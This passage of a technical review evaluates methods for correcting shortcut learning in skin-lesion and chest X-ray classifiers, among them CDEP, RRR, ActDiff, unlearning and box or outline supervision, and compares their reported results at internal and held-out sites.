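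If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, its AUC is roughly the average of the AUC for malignant lesions against patch-free benign ones and the AUC for malignant lesions against patched ones. The AUC against patched lesions must then be about 0.99 for both the ordinary network and the CDEP network. It is about 0.97 even for the network trained without patched images, which could not have learned what patches predict. The patched lesions were probably easier to recognise as benign, or the patches happened to look unlike melanoma.

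The F1 scores also don't show whether the CDEP network ignored the patches. No malignant image has a patch, so adding the patched images to the test set can change F1 only by adding false alarms, which lower it. The network's F1 is 0.73 with or without these images, so it almost never flagged a patched lesion as malignant. Those lesions may have been easy to recognize as benign without the patches, or the network may still have used the patches.

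The researchers also cite Grad-CAM heat maps, in which the patches received less weight after training with CDEP. A more direct test would be to paste patches next to malignant lesions and measure the change in the score, as Nauta's team did.

The heat maps suggested that both the ordinary network and the CDEP network, which was penalised only for using the patches, also used rulers as a shortcut cue. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. A model that detected only rulers would have an AUC of just 0.54.

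### Was the comparison with RRR fair?

RRR did much worse than ordinary training, and Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients interferes with learning relevant features. Another possible explanation is their training set-up. Memory limits forced them to use small batches. They also had to use a learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, of 0.00001, because with a higher rate the loss stopped being a valid number. This was a thousandth of the 0.01 they give for the skin task in general. They could not try a wider range of settings.

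With a very small λ, RRR is almost the same as ordinary training, so under equal conditions some value of λ should give an AUC close to 0.93. An AUC of 0.76 suggests that the network had not trained properly or that the penalty was too strong. The experiment shows that RRR was hard to use on a large network with the available hardware, but it is weak evidence that RRR would do worse than CDEP if both were well tuned.

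### Who marked the patches?

The researchers identified the patches without clinicians, using a program that divides an image into regions of similar colour. They then selected the regions whose average colour was far from what they call "the typical caucasian skin tone". This was practical for thousands of images, and anyone can easily recognise a patch. But the experiment did not test expert annotations, with the cost, disagreements and errors they involve.

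The colour rule also assumes light skin. On a patient with dark skin, it could mark healthy skin or even the lesion as a patch, and CDEP would then train the network to ignore that area. Rieger and colleagues don't report results by skin tone. The rule could also miss patches that are similar in colour to light skin. In the heat maps, the researchers noticed that CDEP worked better on patches that differed more from light skin in colour. They suggest that such patches are easier for the network to identify, but the rule may also have marked them more reliably.

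All the test images came from the same archive as the training images, so the results can't show whether CDEP would help at a clinic that uses no patches, or one that puts them next to suspicious lesions. The gain may not be robust even within the archive, since Friedrich and colleagues later found no improvement in accuracy when they applied CDEP to ISIC images.

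## What happened when others corrected skin-lesion classifiers?

Later corrections to skin-lesion classifiers have had large effects on images that researchers altered or selected to expose a shortcut cue, but small or inconsistent effects on ordinary photographs. Almost none of these corrections used marks that a clinician drew for the purpose.

### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering six methods. They trained VGG16 on ISIC images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches, and used existing masks to show where the patches were. They tested RRR, CDEP, HINT, counterexamples and two variants of RRR. The first variant, RRR-G, penalises the Grad-CAM map instead of the input gradient. The second, RBR, uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training image would change the trained network.

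The first two columns below give accuracy, and the last three give the share of the patch's area that each kind of attribution map highlighted. LIME hides parts of the image in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the model's resulting scores.

| Method | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches on benign images | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 93.0% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
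| RRR | 88.1% | 94.2% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| RRR-G | 88.4% | 92.3% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| RBR | 80.3% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| HINT | 87.7% | 92.8% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 92.6% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

No correction method beat the uncorrected network on the main result, shown in the first column. All the corrected networks except RBR were within a point of it. If the images had the same mix of benign and malignant lesions as in the CDEP experiment, RBR did no better than a model that called every lesion benign, which would score about 81%.

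The researchers had removed every image with a patch from this test set, so the test could not detect the main benefit of correction, which is fewer cancers mistaken for benign lesions because of a nearby patch. Correction could still have raised accuracy on the remaining images by making the network learn more about lesions.

The second column uses the same malignant images, but all of its benign images have patches. Every network did better on this set, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the networks still used the patches to some extent. Another possibility is that the lesions with patches were easier to diagnose, and an experiment described below supports this.

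The attribution figures come only from test images with patches, which are not the images used for the main accuracy result. The highlighted share was lower than the uncorrected network's in 16 of 18 comparisons. With CDEP, it fell from 35.2% to 5.4% when measured with Grad-CAM but rose from 63.6% to 67.4% when measured with LIME.

These two results can both be correct, because the methods measure different things. Grad-CAM uses the network's last feature maps and discards negative values, while LIME measures how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden. CDEP may have changed the feature maps without making the output much less sensitive to the patch.

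The LIME result doesn't prove that CDEP failed, either, because the researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before counting the highlighted area. If CDEP halved the patch's effect on the score and reduced the effect of everything else by more than half, the patch would take up more of the rescaled map. Neither number measures how much the melanoma score would change if someone removed the patch.

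The methods also tended to do best when judged by the kind of map they had penalised during training. For example, RRR-G almost eliminated the patches from Grad-CAM maps, but LIME maps still highlighted about a third of the patches' area. A hospital that checked a correction with the same kind of map it had used for training would therefore overestimate how well the correction worked.

### Erasing the patches

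Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured the change in the score directly in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*. The 21,804 ISIC images, 2,506 of them malignant, had the usual link between benign lesions and patches, which are colour calibration charts. The patch masks came from Rieger and colleagues' colour-based program rather than from clinicians. Nauta's team enlarged the masks because they didn't always cover the whole patch.

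The researchers filled the masked areas of the training images with artificial skin and trained a second VGG16 classifier on the edited images. They then tested both classifiers on images with patches erased or pasted in. For the pasting test, they used 361 malignant images and left out those where the patch would have covered part of the lesion.

| Test images | Measure | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
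| Malignant, unchanged | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with a patch | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch erased | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Pasting a patch into images of skin cancers made the original network miss four-fifths of them. Retraining helped a lot, but the corrected network still missed about half, which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

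Oddly, patches still lowered the retrained network's melanoma scores, even though it had seen almost none in training. To check whether the pasted patches were hiding useful skin, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with artificial skin instead. The scores barely changed, so the patches themselves were responsible. The researchers suspect that the network reacted unpredictably to an unfamiliar object, as Pewton and colleagues' network may have done with dark corners. Erasing a cue from the training images removes its link with the diagnosis but doesn't teach the network to ignore it. Pasting patches into both benign and malignant training images might teach it to, though Nauta's team didn't try this.

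Erasing patches could also create a new cue, because only benign training images contained artificial skin. The researchers found little evidence that the network used this cue. However, filling random areas of patch-free test images with artificial skin lowered the retrained network's sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the original network, so the retrained network may have learned a weak association between artificial skin and benign lesions.

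The table also helps explain Friedrich and colleagues' second column. The original network recognised 78.8% of the benign lesions with patches after the patches were erased, compared with 53.7% of the benign lesions that never had a patch. The lesions with patches were therefore easier to recognise, so a higher score on them is weak evidence that a network uses the patches.

On the unaltered test set, retraining made little difference overall. Sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 86.8% and specificity rose from 75.0% to 77.5%, so there would have been no reason to prefer the corrected network based on this standard test alone. Nauta and colleagues also note that Rieger and colleagues replaced their published CDEP results with a later set, which appears to be the lower of the two versions described in the previous section. CDEP's advantage over simply dropping the patched images is therefore probably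 the smaller of the two reported, 0.01 in AUC.

### Removing or replacing the background

Researchers in Germany removed everything outside the lesion, using a separate network to outline the lesions automatically. They trained classifiers to tell melanomas from moles, using either ISIC images or HAM10000, a collection from clinics in Austria and Australia. The external images came from three sources that had supplied no training data. The AUCs were:

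| Training collection | Internal, full image | Internal, lesion only | External, full image | External, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.647 | 0.765 |
| ISIC | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.851 | 0.874 |

Removing the background lowered the internal scores and raised the external ones, as expected if the background contained shortcut cues. For the networks trained on HAM10000, much of the improvement came on images from a Portuguese hospital, most of which have black corners. These networks had a specificity of only 30.9% on the hospital's full images, and cropping out the corners by hand raised it to 65.8%. On images from two German hospitals, removing the background lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity by 5 to 6 points, possibly because the automatic outlines were worse on those images.

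A dermatologist had also outlined the lesions in the Portuguese images. When the researchers replaced the automatic outlines with the dermatologist's, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 84.4% to 82.0% for the HAM10000 networks and from 86.4% to 76.1% for the ISIC networks. The classifiers had trained on automatic outlines and may have adapted to their style, such as how smooth the edges were or how much skin they included. Expert outlines therefore don't necessarily help a network trained on a different kind of outline.

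*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) replaces image backgrounds without needing people to mark the lesions. It combines two kinds of attribution map from an ordinary classifier, after blanking out the top right of the maps, where HAM10000 images often have a ruler. It treats the highlighted region as the lesion and pastes it onto synthetic skin in one of six tones. The classifier then trains on both the original and edited images.

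The automatic masks were rough, scoring 0.42 for overlap with dermatologists' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. A simple brightness threshold scored 0.55. The correction still clearly helped on edited images. When the researchers put 150 lesions on six skin tones, the uncorrected network changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases and the corrected one in 5.4%. Over five training runs, average accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds rose from 74.5% to 81.5%, with no loss on ordinary images.

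Replacing the skin with random backgrounds worked just as well as the main CAMEO network (81.6% compared with 81.0%), so the realistic skin tones were unnecessary for this result. An earlier version of the method that used a flat colour scored only 56.4%.

Part of the gain may come from training on images edited like the test images. CAMEO, the random-background version and a third method all used training images with lesions pasted onto new backgrounds, and they scored 79.8% to 81.6% on test images made the same way. A method that tried to remove skin-tone information without editing images scored 73.4%, about the same as no correction.

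On 100 real photographs of patients with darker skin, from outside HAM10000, CAMEO raised accuracy from 64% to 66%, a difference of two images. On the 63 photographs that most resembled the training data, it lowered AUC from 0.796 to 0.676. The corrected and uncorrected networks were both trained on a balanced set of 1,548 original images. An uncorrected network trained on all 6,998 images classified 82% of the same 100 photographs correctly, so using more of the data helped far more than the correction did.

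### Naming a cue instead of outlining it

Drawing a mask on every image takes a lot of work. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead let a person give one instruction for the whole dataset, such as "never use rulers".

To find the cues, a program groups images that have similar Grad-CAM maps and look alike, and a person names what the images in each group share. The researchers then collect 70 images that contain a given cue and 70 that don't. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and a simple classifier finds the direction, called a concept activation vector, that best separates the lists for the two sets of images. An image's position along this direction measures how strongly the network detects the cue.

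The researchers did the same for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, using images that experts had already annotated. A small final network then made the diagnosis from the 17 concept scores. To make this network ignore rulers, the researchers applied an RRR penalty to the ruler score instead of to pixels, so nobody had to mark where the rulers were.

To test the method, Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 ISIC images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one class contains a particular cue. The paper is inconsistent about whether the test images lack the cue or are a random selection, but either way the cue no longer identifies the class. The classes are balanced, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

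| Cue and its class in training | Uncorrected | Concept scores only | Concept scores and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hair, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Switching to concept scores alone made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the instruction. It was largest for dark corners, where the share of melanomas the network recognised rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. For rulers, the gain was 2.5 points, much smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was more than 6 points.

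With the same penalty on the dark-corner images, an ordinary two-layer final network reached 83.1%, but a single linear layer reached 47.1%. The cues were easy to detect. In a small test, the concept classifiers recognised all five perfectly, compared with 62.5% to 77.5% accuracy for the clinical concepts. A subtler cue, such as a difference between cameras, might not have such a clear direction, and a person might not notice it in the groups of images.

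Yan and colleagues also tested their method on a separate dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images. They set a network to ignore dark skin as a concept, and its AUC rose from 0.634 to 0.646 overall and from 0.579 to 0.600 for patients with the darkest skin. These gains are much smaller than the best ones on ConfDerm, where the researchers had created the correlation themselves.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) adjusted a trained network using only ten corrected ISIC images, in which the coloured patches were covered by hand with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture. The paper compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and A-ClArC, and reports that it reduced the network's reliance on patches. A-ClArC, from Anders and colleagues, represents an artefact as a direction inside the network and fine-tunes the network to become insensitive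 to it. The comparison treats a rise in accuracy on patched images as a bad sign, because those images are all benign and a network can classify them correctly by relying on the patch.

### Unlearning ink and rulers

Another approach requires labels for whether each image contains a cue, but not for where the cue is. During training, a second classifier learns to detect the cue from the main network's activations, while the main network learns to prevent that detection. If the main network succeeds, its diagnosis can't depend on the cue.

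Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, tested three versions. Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) reverses the second classifier's training signal before it reaches the main network. Turning a Blind Eye (TABE) trains the main network to make the second classifier's answers as uncertain as possible. CLGR combines the two. The researchers labelled rulers by hand and used a colour-based program to find ink, then checked its results. They say that untrained people can often identify such objects quickly.

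The 35,574 ISIC training images didn't naturally produce as much bias as Winkler's team had found in commercial networks. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore removed benign images with ink and added 20 altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They did much the same for rulers, with 18 copies. For testing, they used Winkler's photographs of 130 lesions from Heidelberg, with and without ink, and pasted rulers onto the plain ones. The AUCs were:

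| Training method | Ink test, plain | Ink test, with ink | Ruler test, plain | Ruler test, with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

This is stronger evidence than most of the other studies provide, because the lesions came from a held-out site and each served as its own control. All three versions helped with both cues without meaningfully reducing performance on plain images. But the researchers had exaggerated the cues in training, and they reported only AUCs, which can hide extra false alarms, as in Winkler's ink experiment.

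Unlearning several cues together may be harder. Bissoto, Valle and Avila had earlier used LNTL against seven kinds of artefact at once and concluded that the method was not ready for the task. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that this experiment didn't test the artefacts separately, so some may have interfered with others.

They also tried to make networks unlearn which instrument took the photograph, using image dimensions as a rough guide to the instrument. They tested five network designs on five sets of images, some from ISIC and some from other archives. One unlearning method, TABE, raised the AUC in 18 of the 25 combinations, while another, LNTL, raised it in only 10. On a Korean collection, TABE raised the AUC of ResNeXt-101 from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered that of ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617. A hospital would therefore need to test TABE on its own network before assuming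 that it would help.

### Marking a few points on each new image

The corrections described so far change how a network trains. In *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) instead used marks on each new photograph to correct a trained network without retraining it. Someone places a few points on the lesion and the same number on the background or on artefacts such as rulers. The method then switches off the parts of the network that respond more to the background or artefact points than to the lesion points.

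For each feature map c in the network's last layer, the method adds up its values at the lesion points (P_c) and at the unwanted points (N_c), then calculates a score:

S_c = α · P_c − (1 − α) · N_c

The method keeps the 10% of feature maps with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The setting α determines how much the lesion points count towards the score. With α = 0.2, a feature map with a lesion response of P = 3 and an artefact response of N = 1 scores −0.2, while one with P = 2 and N = 0.1 scores 0.32. The second map ranks higher despite its weaker lesion response because it barely responds to the artefact.

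The researchers tested this on trap sets of ISIC 2019 images, in which the link between artefacts and melanoma reverses between training and testing. The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.584. The AUC rose to 0.750 with 20 points on the lesion and 20 on artefacts, and to 0.722 with one of each. A single pair still gave 0.682 when the artefact point was replaced by one anywhere in the background, which requires no knowledge of the cue.

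Bissoto and colleagues also compared their method with NoiseCrop, from *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), which uses an outline of the lesion to replace the background with noise and enlarge the lesion. NoiseCrop's AUC was 0.727, so one well-placed pair of points was almost as good as a full outline. They think the noise may itself interfere with the network's predictions, and that their method avoids this by leaving the image unchanged.

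The researchers placed the artefact points themselves and took the lesion points from existing or automatic outlines. They didn't measure how long a doctor would take to mark an image or how often doctors would miss an artefact. They also left out hair and gel bubbles, which are hard to mark with a few points. In a clinic, someone would have to mark every new image, whereas training masks only have to be made once.

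### The corrections compared

The table gives the main result of each correction, with the uncorrected network first.

| Study | Cue | Source of marks | Test set | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | Coloured patches | Existing masks | Same archive, no patches | Accuracy 88.4%; 80.3% to 88.4% with correction |
| Nauta and colleagues | Coloured patches | Colour-based program | Same archive, patches pasted next to cancers | Sensitivity 19.1% → 51.2% |
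| German segmentation experiment | Anything outside the lesion | Automatic outlines | Held-out sites | AUC 0.647 → 0.765 (HAM10000), 0.851 → 0.874 (ISIC) |
| Attia and Mukherjee | Background | The network's own attribution maps | Altered images | Changed diagnoses 19.8% → 5.4% |
| Attia and Mukherjee | Background | The network's own attribution maps | External images of darker skin | Accuracy 64% → 66% |
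| Yan and colleagues | Five cues, separately | Named groups and example images | Same archive, cue no longer predictive | Accuracy up 1.6 to 22.3 points |
| Yan and colleagues | Dark skin | Example images | Separate collection | AUC 0.634 → 0.646 |
| *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* | Coloured patches | Ten images cleaned by hand | Same archive | Less reliance on patches |
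| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Ink | Colour-based labels, checked by hand | Held-out site, ink on the skin | AUC 0.902 → 0.957 (best version) |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Rulers | Labels added by hand | Held-out site, rulers pasted in | AUC 0.831 → 0.958 (best version) |
| Bissoto and colleagues | Several artefacts | Researchers' points on test images | Same archive, correlations reversed | AUC 0.584 → 0.750 |

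## Did expert marks help X-ray models at hospitals they had not seen?

Radiologists' marks helped X-ray models at new hospitals in some tests, but made no difference or did harm in others. A detector trained to draw boxes around lesions gained the most, mainly on small findings such as fractures. At new hospitals, explanation penalties based on outlines did no better than ordinary training until the researchers enlarged the outlines and used more images. Several other corrections were not tested at a held-out hospital, so their results show only whether a network relied less on a particular cue.

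### Boxes around lesions

Luo and colleagues trained a classifier and the detector described earlier on the same 28,673 chest radiographs from one institution. The classifier learned from image-level labels for nine findings, while the detector learned from the radiologists' boxes. The external tests used 24,536 radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and a smaller set, NIH-Google, of NIH radiographs that at least three radiologists had labelled for Google.

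The table gives the AUCs for six of the nine findings. The last column is for a detector that learned from only a fifth of the training images.

| Finding | Internal, labels | Internal, boxes | PadChest, labels | PadChest, boxes | PadChest, a fifth of the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mass | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
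| Pneumonia | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The internal test results would have given a hospital no reason to pay for boxes. The two models did not differ significantly on any finding when both had at least 40% of the training images, and both did about as well as three radiologists on a sample of 496 images.

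On PadChest, the classifier's AUC for fractures fell from 0.93 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the detector's fell only to 0.78. The detector also did significantly better on nodules, masses and pneumonia. The two models did not differ significantly on an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, a collapsed lung, tuberculosis or a calcified aorta. Fractures and nodules account for about two-thirds of the detector's total gain across the nine findings.

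The results on NIH-Google were similar. The detector raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.67 for fractures, from 0.68 to 0.80 for nodules or masses, and from 0.84 to 0.87 for a collapsed lung.

The detector trained on a fifth of the images still had an AUC for fractures of 0.74 on PadChest and 0.66 on NIH-Google, well above the AUCs of the classifier trained on all of them. Its internal AUC for fractures was only 0.86, compared with the classifier's 0.93, so a developer who relied on the internal test would have chosen the model that was worse at finding fractures at both held-out sites. On PadChest, however, the detector was slightly but significantly worse than the classifier at finding enlarged hearts, effusions and calcified aortas.

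Adding more images without boxes was a poor substitute for adding boxes. Luo and colleagues added 179,919 CheXpert radiographs to the classifier's training set, making it about seven times as large. The AUC for fractures on PadChest rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, and the AUC for nodules fell from 0.66 to 0.55. On internal data, the extra images lowered performance on four of the nine findings. The researchers suggest that training was dominated by the added images, which came from older patients and had labels that software extracted from reports.

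### Were the boxes responsible?

The two models differed in more than their annotations. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 that received 512 × 512 pixel images, while the detector was built on EfficientNet and received 768 × 768 pixel images, which have 2.25 times as many pixels. The extra detail should matter most for thin fracture lines and small nodules, which are also where the detector gained most.

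The internal results are some evidence against this explanation. On those images, the classifier recognised fractures and nodules about as well as the detector did, so 512 pixels may be enough to see them. But the classifier may have scored well partly by using cues that the other hospitals did not share. To separate the effects, the researchers would need to train a classifier with EfficientNet on the larger images, using only image-level labels.

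The developers also chose the final versions of the classifier and detector differently. During training, they kept the classifier with the best AUCs on a separate set of internal images, but the detector that located lesions most accurately. A hospital marker could raise the AUC on those images without helping the detector to place a box. The detector's selection rule may therefore have favoured a version that used fewer shortcut cues, although the developers needed lesion boxes to apply it.

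Luo and colleagues also measured how well each model located lesions in 880 NIH radiographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a collapsed lung, the classifier scored 0.04 and the detector 0.55. The researchers take results like this as evidence that the classifier relied on the wrong parts of the image. However, they had to derive the classifier's boxes from Grad-CAM maps, and they counted a box as correct only if it overlapped well with the radiologist's. In one example of an enlarged heart, the map highlighted only the left side of the heart, so the resulting box would be counted as wrong even though the region is relevant.

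Better localisation also did not come with better diagnosis. For an enlarged heart, the localisation score rose from 0.08 to 0.79, but the AUC on PadChest stayed at 0.91. For nodules, the localisation scores were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), yet the detector was much better at diagnosing them on PadChest. The comparison uses different collections, so it is only a rough check.

The study is good evidence that a model trained with boxes can transfer better than a common classifier trained without them, but weaker evidence that the boxes caused the whole improvement. The detector did worse on PadChest than on internal data for every finding in the table, and the researchers believe it still used shortcuts, though to a lesser degree.

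### Outlines of a collapsed lung at new hospitals

In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022) used ordinary training, RRR and ActDiff to train the same architecture, a ResNet-50, to detect a collapsed lung. RRR and ActDiff used expert outlines of the collapsed area.

The researchers trained the networks on images from NIH and tested them on images from two hospitals not used in training, Beth Israel Deaconess (the source of MIMIC-CXR) and Stanford (the source of CheXpert). They also tested on a second Stanford group with an average age of almost 90, and on older NIH patients, who were new to the networks but came from the same hospital as the training images.

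The first three AUC columns are for networks trained with the expert outlines on 1,170 images, including those used to choose settings. The last three are for a later experiment with larger masks and 8,540 images.

| Test images | Ordinary, small set | RRR, outlines | ActDiff, outlines | Ordinary, large set | RRR, larger masks | ActDiff, larger masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
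| MIMIC-CXR | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.812 |
| CheXpert | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.826 |
| CheXpert, oldest patients | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| NIH, older patients | 0.734 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.761 | 0.766 | 0.784 |

With the expert outlines and the small training set, neither correction beat ordinary training on any test. RRR was slightly worse at the held-out hospitals, and ActDiff was much worse. Training length might explain part of ActDiff's deficit, because the corrected networks trained for 100 passes through the small set and the ordinary ones for only 15.

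Parmar and colleagues suspected that the outlines excluded useful evidence. They examined recordings of where an expert looked while reading the training images and found that the gaze covered most of the lungs, especially the top. A radiologist confirmed that the edges of both lungs mattered most for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The researchers then marked the lung edges in every training image that showed one.

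On the small training set, the new masks raised ActDiff's AUC by an average of 0.063 across the four new groups of patients. Enlarging the original outlines gave only about a third of that gain. But even with the lung-edge masks, the corrected networks did not consistently beat networks trained the ordinary way.

Expert marks helped X-ray models at hospitals they had not seen only with the larger training set, by an average of 0.0135. The clearest gain at a held-out hospital was ActDiff's on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.783 to 0.812. For the ordinary Stanford patients, the gains were 0.003 or less. The researchers averaged only three training runs per method in this experiment, and most of the differences are within the margin of error.

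The larger training set also removed most of the harm from the tight outlines. Averaged over the four new groups, ordinary training and ActDiff both had an AUC of about 0.775, and RRR was within 0.001 of them. The choice of region therefore mattered most when there were few training images, which is also when developers would most want help from experts.

The lung-edge masks may have worked partly because they let the network use chest drains as a cue. A drain usually crosses the edge of the lung, so a mask of that area includes part of it, while a tight outline of the collapsed area excludes more of it. Since drains also predict a collapsed lung at other hospitals, a network that uses them can score well at a held-out site and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain.

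### Patients without a chest drain

Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) tested those patients directly in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. They used 12,047 radiographs, 2,669 of which showed a collapsed lung, and trained networks with three levels of annotation: image-level labels, boxes and outlines. The marks were part of what the network had to predict, as in the detector study, rather than a constraint on its attribution map.

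With outlines, any part of the drain outside the collapsed area counts as background, as a hospital token does for the detector. This makes the drain less useful for predicting the labels.

The hard test compared patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. A network that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0 on it.

| Annotation in training | AUC, all test images | AUC, drain misleading |
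|---|---|---|
| Image-level labels | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

The three networks scored about the same on the ordinary test, but on the hard test the one trained on image-level labels did slightly worse than guessing. Saab and colleagues also tried two methods that look for groups of likely errors without any marks. These helped less than boxes did, scoring 0.559 and 0.634 on the hard test. Outlines for as few as 300 collapsed lungs raised the AUC by about 0.20 over training on labels alone.

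Even the network trained on outlines did worse when the drain was misleading. The tip of a drain can lie inside the collapsed area, and the tube's position is a clue to where that area is. Collapsed lungs with drains may also look different from those without.

Boxes were less useful on skin images. Saab and colleagues repeated the experiment on the trap sets described in the previous section, where the links between artefacts and melanoma reverse at test time. The AUC was 0.359 with labels, 0.305 with boxes and 0.727 with outlines. The boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than the outlines, and more of the artefacts fell inside them.

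All these results are internal, because the training and test images for each task came from the same collection. They are compatible with the weak external results for outlines. If many patients with a collapsed lung at the new hospital have drains, a network that ignores drains loses a cue that is still predictive there. Its overall AUC might then stay the same or fall, even though it had become safer for patients without drains. Neither team tested drain-free patients at a held-out hospital, which would settle this.

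### Reversing the link between hospital and disease

Viviano and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on 5,542 radiographs from PadChest and NIH. They created a link between the disease and the hospital in the training images, where 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of the others came from NIH. They reversed these proportions in the test images.

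A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on new images with the training proportions and 0.10 on images with those proportions reversed. If the AUC on the reversed test falls between 0.10 and the score without any link between hospital and diagnosis, this suggests that the network used both the heart and the hospital.

A second task linked pneumonia to the direction of the X-ray beam, again at 90%. The networks trained on 2,696 images from the RSNA pneumonia collection, in which boxes mark the suspicious areas. For comparison, the researchers repeated both tasks without a link. They trained each network ten times and averaged the AUCs:

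| Training method | Hospital link reversed | No hospital link | Beam link reversed | No beam link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The adversarial method has the same purpose as ActDiff but works like the unlearning methods for skin images. It uses a second network trained to distinguish full images from masked ones.

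The hospital link lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.23, and the best correction, training on masked images, recovered less than a third of that. The gains from ActDiff and GradMask were smaller than the ordinary network's standard deviation between training runs (0.05), and RRR made the result worse.

The beam link reduced performance more. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, close to the 0.10 expected from using the beam direction alone. ActDiff raised it to 0.68, the largest improvement in the table. GradMask raised it only to 0.49, about chance level, which means the network was no longer misled but had not learned to recognise pneumonia.

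The marks did not help when there was no link to correct. GradMask and RRR had AUCs within 0.01 of ordinary training, but ActDiff lowered the AUC by 0.30 for enlarged hearts and 0.16 for pneumonia. Masked training detected pneumonia no better than chance, possibly because healthy images have no pneumonia to put in a box. If the researchers scrambled those images completely, the network could have learned to detect scrambling, which is useless on ordinary radiographs.

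### How much did the marks contribute?

Viviano and colleagues suspected that ActDiff did harm because its penalty was too strong, so they searched again and allowed much smaller values of λ. For enlarged hearts without a link, the new search gave a λ of 10⁻¹⁶, which in effect switches the correction off, and the AUC returned to 0.93.

The pneumonia results from this search are harder to explain. With the beam link reversed, a λ of about 10⁻¹² gave an AUC of 0.71, slightly better than the original 0.68. A penalty that small should barely affect training, yet the ordinary network scored only 0.20. Without the link, a similarly tiny penalty gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training. The researchers think that the small boxes make the penalty unusually strong. Much of the difference could also have come from other settings, such as the learning rate, which in the reversed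 task was nearly 600 times lower for ActDiff than for the ordinary network. Passing the scrambled images through the network might also have had a side effect.

The choice of validation images also mattered. In the main experiment, these images had the reversed link. The researchers later repeated the two tasks with validation images that had the same link as the training images. They set λ to 1 because they could not use those images to choose a good value.

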